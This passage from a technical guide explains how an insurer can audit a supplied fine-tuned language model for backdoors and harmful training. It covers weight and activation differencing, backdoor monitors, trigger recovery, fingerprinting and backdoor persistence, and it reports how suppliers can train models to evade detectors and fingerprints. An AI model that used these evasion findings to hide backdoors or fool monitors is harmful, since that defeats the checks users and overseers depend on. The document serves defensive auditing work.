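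A method that examines the model's internals can make the same mistake. FuseLLM-7B was trained to imitate the output probabilities of three models. Its weights closely match those of one of them, Llama-2-7B, but have a similarity of 0.02 or less with those of the other two. AttnDiff, one such method, nevertheless gave each of the other two a score of about 0.79. The AttnDiff study counts this as successfully tracing all the sources, which is reasonable when investigating copying. But an examiner who needs a reference model for measuring changes to the weights should use only Llama-2-7B.

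Heavy training can also hide a model's real parent. NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B descends from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found that its one-word answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

If the true parent isn't on the list of candidates, the top match may still look plausible. When Wu and colleagues removed the true bases from their list, a model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. After they also removed the chat versions and the models with the same teacher, the top two scores were within 1% of each other in four of the five. A narrow lead may therefore suggest that the parent is missing, although nobody has established how narrow it has to be.

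The examiner should keep every candidate that the tests can't rule out and repeat the tampering comparisons with each as the reference. If the insurer can't tell whether its model came from a base model or from the developer's chat version, it needs clean controls built from both. A calibration shift that appears only against the base-model controls could come from the developer's ordinary post-training. If the shift also appears against the chat-version controls, it is harder to attribute to that post-training.

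## Comparing weights and internal activations

An examiner who has the suspect's files and knows its parent can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each weight matrix $W$, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}$$

Subtracting one version's weights from the other's requires no test questions or guesses about triggers. It shows at once whether anything changed, where and by how much, but finding out what the change does is much harder.

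### Whether, where and how much

The two models have the same weights if every entry of every $\Delta W$ is zero. If only some matrices differ, the training did not change the others. The usual measure of the size of $\Delta W$ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which the examiner can divide by the norm of the original matrix. In Khilar's small models, an ordinary clean fine-tune changed the weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of their size.

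The insurer can already check part of the supplier's account. If the supplier used rank-8 LoRA only on the attention matrices, as it might claim, then the change to each attention matrix should have rank at most 8, apart from small rounding errors, and all other matrices should be unchanged. If other matrices changed too, or the attention changes have a higher rank than rounding can explain, the supplier did something it hasn't described.

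In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study of backdoors written directly into a model's weights, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out that such edits change a few weight vectors by a lot, while fine-tuning and quantization change the weights broadly. An examiner should therefore look at the largest changes to single neurons as well as the totals for each layer.

The size of the weight difference between two models is a poor guide to the purpose of the change. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones using only the norm of the difference, and got AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.74. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) The norm also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. It can be large even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed,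 because differently arranged weights can compute the same function. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't rearrange weights, so a very large difference between two models with nearly identical outputs needs an explanation.

### Breaking the difference into directions

A matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation $a$ into the output $Wa$, so a fine-tune adds $\Delta W a$ to what the reference model would have computed. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this addition into separate effects:

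$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is an input pattern, $u_i$ is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect, with the strongest first. Here is a small invented example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0.004 \\ 0.04 & -0.003 \end{pmatrix} = 0.05 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.005 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

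An input of (1, 0) moves the output by 0.05 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An input of (0, 1) moves it by 0.005 in another direction. The first effect accounts for 99% of the squared size of the change, so an examiner with limited time would study it first. A real matrix has thousands of such effects, and examiners hope that the few strongest correspond to what the model newly learned to do.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the leading directions to monitor a model while it runs. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 40 per layer. For each token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It records the lowest and highest values that ordinary traffic produces, flags any input that produces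 a value outside that range, and then widens the range to include the new value.

In the example, an activation of (0.8, −0.5) has a similarity of 0.08 with the leading direction, and one of (0.5, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.99. If the similarity for ordinary inputs had never gone above 0.5, the monitor would flag the second activation.

False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. An ordinary input causes one only if it is the highest or lowest so far in some direction. Among $n$ inputs in random order, the latest has a $1/n$ chance of being the highest in a given direction and the same chance of being the lowest. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be lower because one unusual input may be the highest or lowest in several directions at once.

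Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of them, it flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations, with false positive rates below 1% on ordinary chat and on MMLU questions. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. They attributed the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary traffic. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

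These rates are per triggered request, so they don't measure how often the method would expose a backdoored model before anyone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that a search through recorded traffic can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears there. The insurer would benefit more from keeping the monitor running once the assistant is in service.

They also passed a million conversations through three published chat models and read those with the most extreme similarities. In all three models, a few directions concerned prompts for the image generator Midjourney. About 0.1% of the open training data for one of them, OLMo 7B, involved Midjourney. Politics made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the same data, but none of the directions' summaries mentioned it. So an odd subject among the leading directions doesn't prove tampering, and the training data may include subjects that don't appear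 among them.

### Turning directions into words

An examiner can also interpret the directions without any traffic. Passing a direction through the model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the change makes the model more likely to write.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, two of which made the model bring up whales. The best version first estimated how the later layers would transform each direction. It ranked a token naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

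Scoring the method this way requires knowing the right word. An examiner who doesn't know it would have to spot "whale" among sixteen ranked lists for every layer. Comparison with the study's clean controls also revealed two false successes. In one, refusal words seemed to reveal a backdoor that stops refusals, but the comparison showed that they didn't. As with perplexity differencing, the insurer should read its controls' lists first.

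In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in sentences. It worked in two proof-of-concept settings, one of which was reporting hidden behaviours.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Comparing activations shows what the altered weights do when the model reads something. The text need not have anything to do with the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, ran pairs of models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. For each position $j$, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

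$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left( h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x) \right)$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $x$ and $N$ is the number of texts. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and leaves what the fine-tune adds everywhere. The researchers then converted $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which made its output resemble its training data.

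One of the models had developed a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The tokens associated with its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

To test how much this helps, the team gave the results to an AI agent that didn't know what the models had been trained on. The 33 model organisms had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and included models with planted false facts and models trained on harmful advice. With the activation results and five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty chances. The agent with the activation results gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

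The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can predict them better by always representing cake, even when it reads about something else. When the researchers removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting their training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

If this explanation is right, varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The team mixed ordinary web text with 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents clearly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably name even the subject. In one small Llama model, the one-to-ten mix removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

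Ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace. The method is therefore best at finding the main subject of a narrow fine-tune. For the insurer's model, that subject would be insurance, which the supplier has declared. A hidden behaviour taught by a small part of the data would probably be much harder to detect.

*Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that score higher as the next token on ordinary text after fine-tuning, so it doesn't need access to activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns activation differences into short descriptions. These descriptions named the word for most of the models trained to keep a word secret, but the paper doesn't test the method on fine-tunes with a broad or unknown purpose.

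### CANARY

Knowing the subject of the fine-tuning data doesn't show whether the training was harmful. A medical dataset might contain only sound advice, or 99% sound advice and 1% dangerous advice. *CANARY* tries to distinguish these cases with 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the same field.

For each prompt, the method takes the difference $\Delta h$ between the two models' activations at the last token. It passes this through a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the base model that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of a large set. It then deletes the features that mostly reflect writing style and measures what remains:

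$$S(x) = \left\| \text{Dec}\bigl(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\bigr) \right\|^2$$

Enc and Dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and the mask performs the deletion. The examiner compares the average score with that of a clean fine-tune.

In the main experiment, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the medical advice was harmful. The model's replies showed no clear sign of harm until the share reached 7.5%, even with the difference between the models' outputs exaggerated. Adding harmless legal text or random tokens instead gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so extra data alone didn't raise the score.

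Results on the other models were weaker. Three of the four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 at some tested dose, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82 with 5% harmful data, because scores for its clean fine-tunes varied far more. Training with rank-4 LoRA reduced the main model's AUROC to between 0.815 and 0.862. Suppliers often use LoRA, so the insurer's result will probably be closer to these figures than to 1.000.

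There are also reasons to distrust the perfect score of 1.000. The paper appears to compare the scores of individual prompts under a contaminated model and a clean one. If so, the result doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model from another supplier. The stated false positive rate, below 2.5%, comes from the choice of threshold, not from counting false alarms. The size of the effect also hardly grew between 1% and 20% harmful data, so an examiner can't use the score to estimate how much harmful data there was.

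A formula in the paper puts the smallest detectable share at 0.3% for the main model. But with the paper's own numbers, the formula gives an AUROC of only about 0.54 at that share, little better than guessing. All four models have at most 2 billion parameters, and all the harmful data were medical.

### Comparing with known harmful and harmless fine-tunes

*CANARY* looks for a shift without any examples of harmful training. Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, starts from such examples. The examiner fine-tunes copies of the base model to comply with harmful requests, further copies to refuse them, and others on harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming. Averaging the weight differences of the harmful copies gives a reference point $\mu_C$. The refusing and harmless copies together give another, $\mu_N$. TRACE then approximates the suspect's weight difference as a mixture:

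$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

Neither coefficient may be negative. If the best fit has $\gamma_C = 0.2$ and $\gamma_N = 0.6$, the score is 0.25. This means only that the change lies nearer to the harmless reference, not that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

Bao and colleagues trained 190 copies of each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The score rose with the harmful share almost without exception, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. To check that TRACE doesn't just react to harmful prompts, they trained pairs of models on the same prompts, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. TRACE still distinguished the two kinds of model.

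They also ran versions of several other methods on the same models. The table shows the AUROC for separating harmful fine-tunes from the others, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | Same data sources as the references | Same prompts, compliance against refusal | Different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *CANARY* | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
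| Size of the weight difference | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Leading directions, after *Watch the Weights* | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on labelled models | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

TRACE had an advantage because it alone used harmful fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison. *Watch the Weights* was designed to monitor inputs, not to score whole models. Even so, *CANARY*'s fall from 1.000 to about 0.7 is a reason not to rely on its original result. The models in this test were larger, and most used LoRA, on which *CANARY* had already done worse.

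TRACE needs four to eight reference models per purpose, few enough for a small audit. Most of its tests used 100 training examples per model, but the score still tracked the share of harmful examples when the researchers trained two of the base models on 10,000 varied examples. The score also tended to be higher for models that complied with more harmful requests.

An examiner still has to set a threshold. The range of scores varies with the base model and can shift with the training settings, so the examiner would need to score their own clean controls before deciding that a score such as 0.25 is high.

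### Naming a trigger from the weights

A model that complies with harmful requests only after a secret phrase poses a different problem. Khilar's method tries to name the phrase. The idea is that a fine-tune which taught the model to watch for a word must have changed how the early layers respond to that word. For each token $k$, the method takes the activation $x_k$ that the token produces in the base model, passes it through the weight difference, and compares the result with clean fine-tunes:

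$$z_k = \frac{\|\Delta W x_k\| - m_k}{s_k}$$

where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of the same quantity among the clean fine-tunes.

The small matrix used earlier shows why the comparison is necessary. Suppose one token's activation is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), and the change moves their outputs by 0.05 and 0.005 respectively. Suppose also that clean fine-tunes move the first output by 0.048 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the second by 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The first token then scores 0.5 and the second scores 8, so the second is the one to investigate even though its output moved less.

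The method ranks tokens by their highest score across the places it scans and reports the top one. For the model that agrees with wrong answers after "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two kinds of model. Khilar had fixed the procedure before testing it on those backdoors. The training data also included decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so detecting an unusual phrase wasn't enough to identify the trigger.

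The same scores can be used to flag a model as backdoored. When they were tested for this, rescaling removed the two false alarms described earlier, but the test included only six clean models, so the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

A word found by the scan is also only a lead. In one model, the trigger was still the top result after the backdoor was gone. In another, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were reset to their original values. The examiner has to enter the suspected phrase and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

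The method ignores numbers and words shorter than three letters, so it would miss a backdoor that depends on a date, such as the credential backdoor described earlier. All these results come from small models and one synthetic task.

### Audits by AI models, with no reference

The most recent approach needs no parent model. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 217 model files one at a time. The researchers had planted a backdoor in 114 of the files by editing a few weights, and the other 103 were unedited public models. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours, and the auditor could inspect the weights and run the model. It had no reference model and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. It could label the file tampered with, clean or undetermined.

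| Auditor | Files | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged an unedited model as edited, so a flag from either is substantial evidence, at least for edits of this kind. Clean verdicts are much less useful, because Astra never gave one and Opus gave one to 41% of the edited files.

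Zeng and colleagues then turned some of what the AI auditors had looked for into fixed measurements, such as whether the weights of a single neuron are unusually large or small for its layer. They added other measurements based on how the edits work and trained a simple classifier on 151 of the models. On the remaining 66, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With only 31 unedited models, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

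The classifier is quick to run, but a company that screened 1,000 clean downloads with it could expect about 97 false alarms. All 114 edited files were variants of three base models, made with the same family of edits, and such variants appeared in both the training and the test files. The results therefore don't show how well the classifier or the auditors would detect a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, which changes the weights in a different way.

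### Where the methods fail

Most of these methods fail without the true parent model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their monitor on the full weights, without subtracting a base model, in five models that other researchers had poisoned while training them on human feedback. When they subtracted the base, the monitor had flagged at least 98.7% of triggered conversations in each model. Without subtraction, it flagged all of them in two models but only 7% in another, where it also raised false alarms on about 10% of ordinary inputs. TRACE, *CANARY* and Khilar's method also start from a trusted base model.

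The reference doesn't always have to be the immediate parent. In Minder and colleagues' tests on two small models with planted false facts, the agent did about as well when the reference was the base model as when it was the chat version the fine-tuning started from. Narrow training that comes last can evidently be detected even when the difference between the models also includes all the earlier assistant training.

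Extensive legitimate training can still hide a smaller undisclosed change. Zhong and Raghunathan also measured the overall size of the activation difference in the five poisoned models, which had received safety training at the same time as the backdoor. In three of them, harmful requests without the trigger exceeded the alarm level more often than requests with it. The safety training had changed the activations more than the backdoor had. These methods are well suited to the insurer's light fine-tune but would be poorly suited to a model with months of further training.

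Failures are harder to predict when the kind of alteration is unfamiliar. When Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on models with a backdoor, its AUROC was 0.232, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because it tended to rate the backdoored models as less harmful than the clean ones. Adding backdoored models to the reference set raised the AUROC to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.563 on one base model to 0.990 on another. The added references apparently came from the same backdoor dataset as the test models, and an examiner is unlikely to have such a close match in practice.

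The same concern applies to detectors developed on known backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separated backdoored from clean LoRA adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using little more than the size of the weight changes. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but leaves to future work attackers who adapt to the detector and larger differences in the data. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. In Bao and colleagues' comparison, the trained detector PEFTGuard scored only 0.15 on a kind of change it wasn't built for.

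Suppliers who know the methods can also train against them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found that backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts mostly disappeared from the activation and output comparisons, but the best weight-based readout still found them. Other alterations hid the backdoor from the weight-based readouts but left it visible in activations and outputs. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an examiner should use at least one weight-based method and at least one that compares activations or outputs.

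Hiding a backdoor from detection sometimes weakens it. In preliminary tests, Haselhorst and colleagues found that suppressing the activation gap they look for always had this effect. But Khilar found that models trained specifically against the trigger-identification method kept a fully working backdoor, and the method no longer identified the trigger in any of them. The trigger still ranked first at one or more of the places the method scans, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false positives such a list would produce for clean models.

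Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights can find. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Another paper Khilar cites considers backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned examples. It argues that if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, an examiner with the weights can in principle reconstruct what the model learned.

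## What later training erases and what survives it

Training a model further after altering it can repair much of the damage the alteration did and bring the model's scores back to normal. This recovery training isn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything, since a developer may want to fix a model's arithmetic after a fine-tune has ruined it.

Recovery training can affect the visible damage (lower scores, higher perplexity, worse calibration), the marks that tie a model to its parent, and the hidden behaviour. One of these can disappear while another remains, so an examiner can't infer from the loss of one that the others have gone too. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Malice in Agentland* that backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data, while success at ordinary tasks rose. In one of Khilar's small models, by contrast, the backdoor had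 stopped working but the trigger could still be read from the weights.

### Scores, perplexity and calibration

Developers can often recover lost benchmark points. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), fine-tuning lowered at least one unrelated benchmark score in 13 of 14 pairings of a model with a training task. In the worst case, training on medical exam questions cut a Qwen model's score on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The paper compares ways of repairing such damage without retraining. Fine-tuning lowered a few scores and raised many others, so an incomplete repair would probably also show up in individual scores rather than in the average.

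Perplexity on ordinary text should be even easier to restore, because training a model to predict the next token lowers it directly. But the repair may not extend to kinds of text missing from the new training data. If the insurer's supplier had repaired its model with web pages, perplexity on medical advice might still be high.

Further training can worsen calibration, but it can also restore it, as Xiao and colleagues showed. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) recovered much of the calibration lost in post-training by averaging a model's weights from before and after post-training.

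Different training reduces two other side effects. Retraining restored the chat quality of crudely made model organisms, and mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations.

### The weight difference

Later training doesn't normally return the weights to their old values. It adds a second change to the first:

$$W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}} = \Delta W_{\text{alteration}} + \Delta W_{\text{recovery}}$$

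The sum is zero only if the second change exactly undoes the first. The examiner sees only the sum, so a large recovery term can hide a small alteration.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested how well one kind of alteration remains visible. The audit looks for models whose refusals someone has removed, and combines two measures. One compares how far apart the suspect's activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie with how far apart the reference's lie. The other is the share of the squared weight change that belongs to its strongest direction:

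$$E = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

For the small matrix in the previous section, $E$ is 0.99. Removing refusals often changes the weights in only a few directions, which makes $E$ high. On 57 public models without refusals and 37 with harmless changes, the two measures had an AUROC of 0.95 together, and 0.84 and 0.90 separately.

Six full fine-tunes that Hurtado did not design to evade the detector left $E$ high, even though the models stopped refusing requests. Training one small model to evade the detector hid both signals and lowered its benchmark scores only slightly.

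The audit also depends on a genuine reference. When Hurtado compared an altered chat model with the raw base model instead of the original chat version, $E$ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the alteration. If the supposed reference is itself altered, however, the difference between the two files may be too small to notice. The insurer should therefore download the reference from the original developer and check its hash, rather than accept a copy from the supplier.

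### Marks of descent

Some owners plant a mark in a model to recognise copies of it. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept their marks after ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. The MEraser method (2025) removed planted ownership marks, and perplexity returned close to its earlier level. Research from September 2025 found that many fingerprinting methods fail against an opponent who knows how they work.

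Other marks are natural features of the weights or activations, and some survive a great deal of training. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their method, TrFP, against several older ones by comparing Llama-2-7B with descendants trained on a further 5 million to 700 billion tokens. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 is the threshold for calling two models related.

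| Method | What it compares | 5 million tokens | 13 billion tokens | 700 billion tokens | Average for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, entry by entry | 0.998 | 0.928 | 0.508 | 0.03 |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 0.994 | 0.463 | 0.016 | 0.00 |
| REEF | Activations | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| AttnDiff | Attention | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.75 |
| TrFP | Changes in activations from layer to layer | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.25 |

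HuRef was one of the two best methods on LeaFBench, but here its mark had almost vanished after 700 billion tokens. REEF and AttnDiff kept their high scores, but they also gave high scores to unrelated models, so those scores are weak evidence of descent. In AttnDiff's original evaluation, unrelated families had scored below 0.22. This disagreement is a reason to calibrate any such method on known models before using it.

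Part of the problem is the CKA formula that both methods use, which gives inflated scores when there are few prompts and many activation values per prompt. Tang and colleagues compared two unrelated sets of random numbers, each the size of 200 prompts with 8,192 activation values per prompt, and got a score of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001. Even with the correction, seven independently developed models still averaged 0.69. The same seven with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike.

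TrFP avoids comparing the activations themselves. It measures how much each layer changes them, relative to their size:

$$\rho_l = \frac{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

where $h_l$ is the activation entering layer $l$ at the last token of a prompt. If an activation of length 10 changes by 2 in one layer, $\rho$ is 0.2. If it then has length 11 and changes by 5.5 in the next layer, $\rho$ is 0.5. The method also records how much $\rho$ rose or fell from the layer before (here, by 0.3) and how far the activation has moved from its starting point. It does this for 200 prompts and compares the resulting patterns. At the 0.5 threshold, it correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs in a test on seven model families.

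A mark can also depend on a behaviour that someone wants to remove. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal patterns behind their refusals. These patterns survived fine-tuning, quantization and merging, but similarity to the parent model fell to about 0.5 when an attack broke the safety training. Unrelated models scored close to zero, so an examiner could still have recognised the model's family.

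### Backdoors that disappear, change or persist

A defender can try to train a backdoor away without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied one such method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

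A set of 115 experiments used Qwen3-8B as an assistant with software tools. The original backdoors deleted files or transferred money in response to cues such as the user's location or language. The first step of the defense alone erased 56% of these backdoors. In another 19% of cases, the original trigger set off the defender's planted action instead of the attacker's. Another 15% of the backdoors kept working, and 10% partly survived.

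The second step removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. However, a model can stop acting on a trigger and still recognise it. Huang and colleagues trained their models to write a fixed phrase whenever a trigger appeared, so that recognition could be measured separately from the action. In three models trained to acknowledge the defender's trigger but refuse the harmful action, recognition stayed at 100% after the action had stopped. In another model, the middle layers still held traces of the attacker's trigger even though its answers were normal again.

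Removing a known backdoor can also leave another active, as happened in 8 of 60 cases where a model had several. All these results come from one model, one test environment and one training schedule.

### How TrFP and SELF fared against evasion

Tang and colleagues also simulated an opponent who tries to disguise a model's origin. The opponent knew exactly how TrFP works but not which prompts the owner would use, so it trained against its own prompts. Similarity to the parent fell towards −1 on those prompts but stayed above the 0.5 threshold throughout on the owner's private ones. Strengthening the attack reduced similarity on the private prompts only a little further and made Falcon3-7B substantially worse at its normal tasks.

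Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, took another route and built a mark that uses no prompts at all. It comes from two matrices in each attention layer, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which the method combines in two ways:

$$X = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad Y = W_Q^\top W_K$$

For each of the first eight layers, the method takes the 256 largest singular values of $X$ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of $Y$, and scales each list so that its squares sum to 1. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries in their lists. If one model's list is (6, 3, 2) and another's is (9, 6, 2), the scaled lists are (0.86, 0.43, 0.29) and (0.82, 0.55, 0.18), and the distance is 0.26. In tests, rearranging a model's weights without changing what it computes never produced a distance above 0.03.

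Zhang and colleagues call two models related if their distance is below 24. The descendant of Llama-2-7B with 700 billion tokens of further training was 12.7 from the original, and unrelated models were at least 34.5 away. A version that other researchers had cut down to 1.3 billion parameters was only just under the threshold, at 23.3.

They then simulated an attacker who knew exactly how the method worked. When the attacker tried to make Llama-2-7B look unrelated to its original, the distance stayed below 17 even after perplexity had risen so high that the model was useless. When the attacker tried to make the model imitate Qwen2.5-7B, it ended up at a distance of 52.7 from Qwen and only 6.1 from the original Llama. Its perplexity on one test set reached 4,071, and the researchers treat anything above 60 as unacceptable. These figures are averages over four random seeds.

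The opponents in both studies were well informed, which makes the tests much more useful than tests against accidental changes, but they weren't very capable in other ways. Tang and colleagues attacked two small models, and their opponent's prompts tested truthfulness while the private prompts concerned toxic language. An opponent whose prompts happened to resemble the private ones might have done better. The attack on SELF wrecked the only model it was tried on, so it may just have been clumsy. In both studies, the people who simulated the opponent had also invented the defence. Tang and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work.

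In Hurtado's study, by contrast, training against the detector succeeded with little downside. The marks used by TrFP and SELF may be harder to disguise than signs of missing refusals, but each study tested only one or two models, which is too few to establish that.

### Keeping the probes private

The TrFP result is a good reason for examiners to keep a private probe set, a collection of test inputs that the supplier has never seen. The insurer can write these inputs from old claims letters and internal questions. Taking them from a public benchmark is riskier, because a supplier could guess which benchmark was used. The set doesn't have to be large. Tang and colleagues found that results fluctuated with 10 to 20 prompts and were nearly stable with 100 to 200.

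The insurer can keep its prompts secret by running the model on its own machines. Prompts it sends to a supplier's API are no longer private, so it should hold some back for later checks.

Running both public and private probes can also expose attempted evasion. Unrelated models scored 0.25 on average with TrFP, so a score near −1 would be suspicious on its own. If a supplier trained a model against the public probes, the model could score near −1 on those and much higher on the private ones.

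### Examining earlier checkpoints

If the supplier kept checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from before the recovery training, the examiner can test them for damage that the final model no longer shows. In this invented example, the insurer saves checkpoints of its clean control at the same stages as the supplier's model.

| Stage | Suspect's general knowledge | Clean control's general knowledge | Difference |
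|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 |
| After the first training stage | 71.0% | 77.5% | −6.5 |
| Final model | 77.0% | 77.5% | −0.5 |

The final difference could easily be noise, but the drop after the first stage needs an explanation. The checkpoint also splits the weight difference into its two parts, so the examiner can study the first change without the second.

The experiments by Huang and colleagues support testing a model after each stage of training. When the defender's training redirected a trigger to a new action, someone who tested only the final model for the original action would have concluded that the trigger was harmless. But testing an earlier copy doesn't always reveal more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors seldom worked right after the original training and became active only in later stages, while capability scores matched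 those of clean models throughout.

The examiner has to rely on the supplier for these checkpoints. CoSAI recommends signing a model after every modification, which would make it harder to replace the checkpoints later with ones that hide a change. A supplier without checkpoints may have deleted them to save space.

### Measuring how quickly a suspect relearns

If an examiner finds nothing in the checkpoints or with private probes, they can train the suspect model on the behaviour in question and see how easily it learns. People relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect first described by Hermann Ebbinghaus and known in psychology as savings. A similar effect occurs in neural networks.

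Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. After a switch from German to French, a model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled audio (25.4%). But models that had lost their first language relearned it 14% faster than models never trained on it learned it. The traces were mainly in the earliest layers, and replacing those with layers from a model without the early exposure removed much or all of the advantage. These were speech models, so the 14% may not carry over to chat models.

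Measuring relearning savings always requires a baseline, and *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have used different baselines, including the learner's own earlier progress and models that never saw the material. A matched clean fine-tune is the natural choice for an examiner.

The test by Kane and colleagues that frees only a small share of the weights puts relearning to use in an audit. They call it limited-parameter fine-tuning, and it works like this:

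1. Collect a few hundred examples that openly show the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Train the suspect on them for about 100 steps, letting only a random share $p$ of the trainable weights change.
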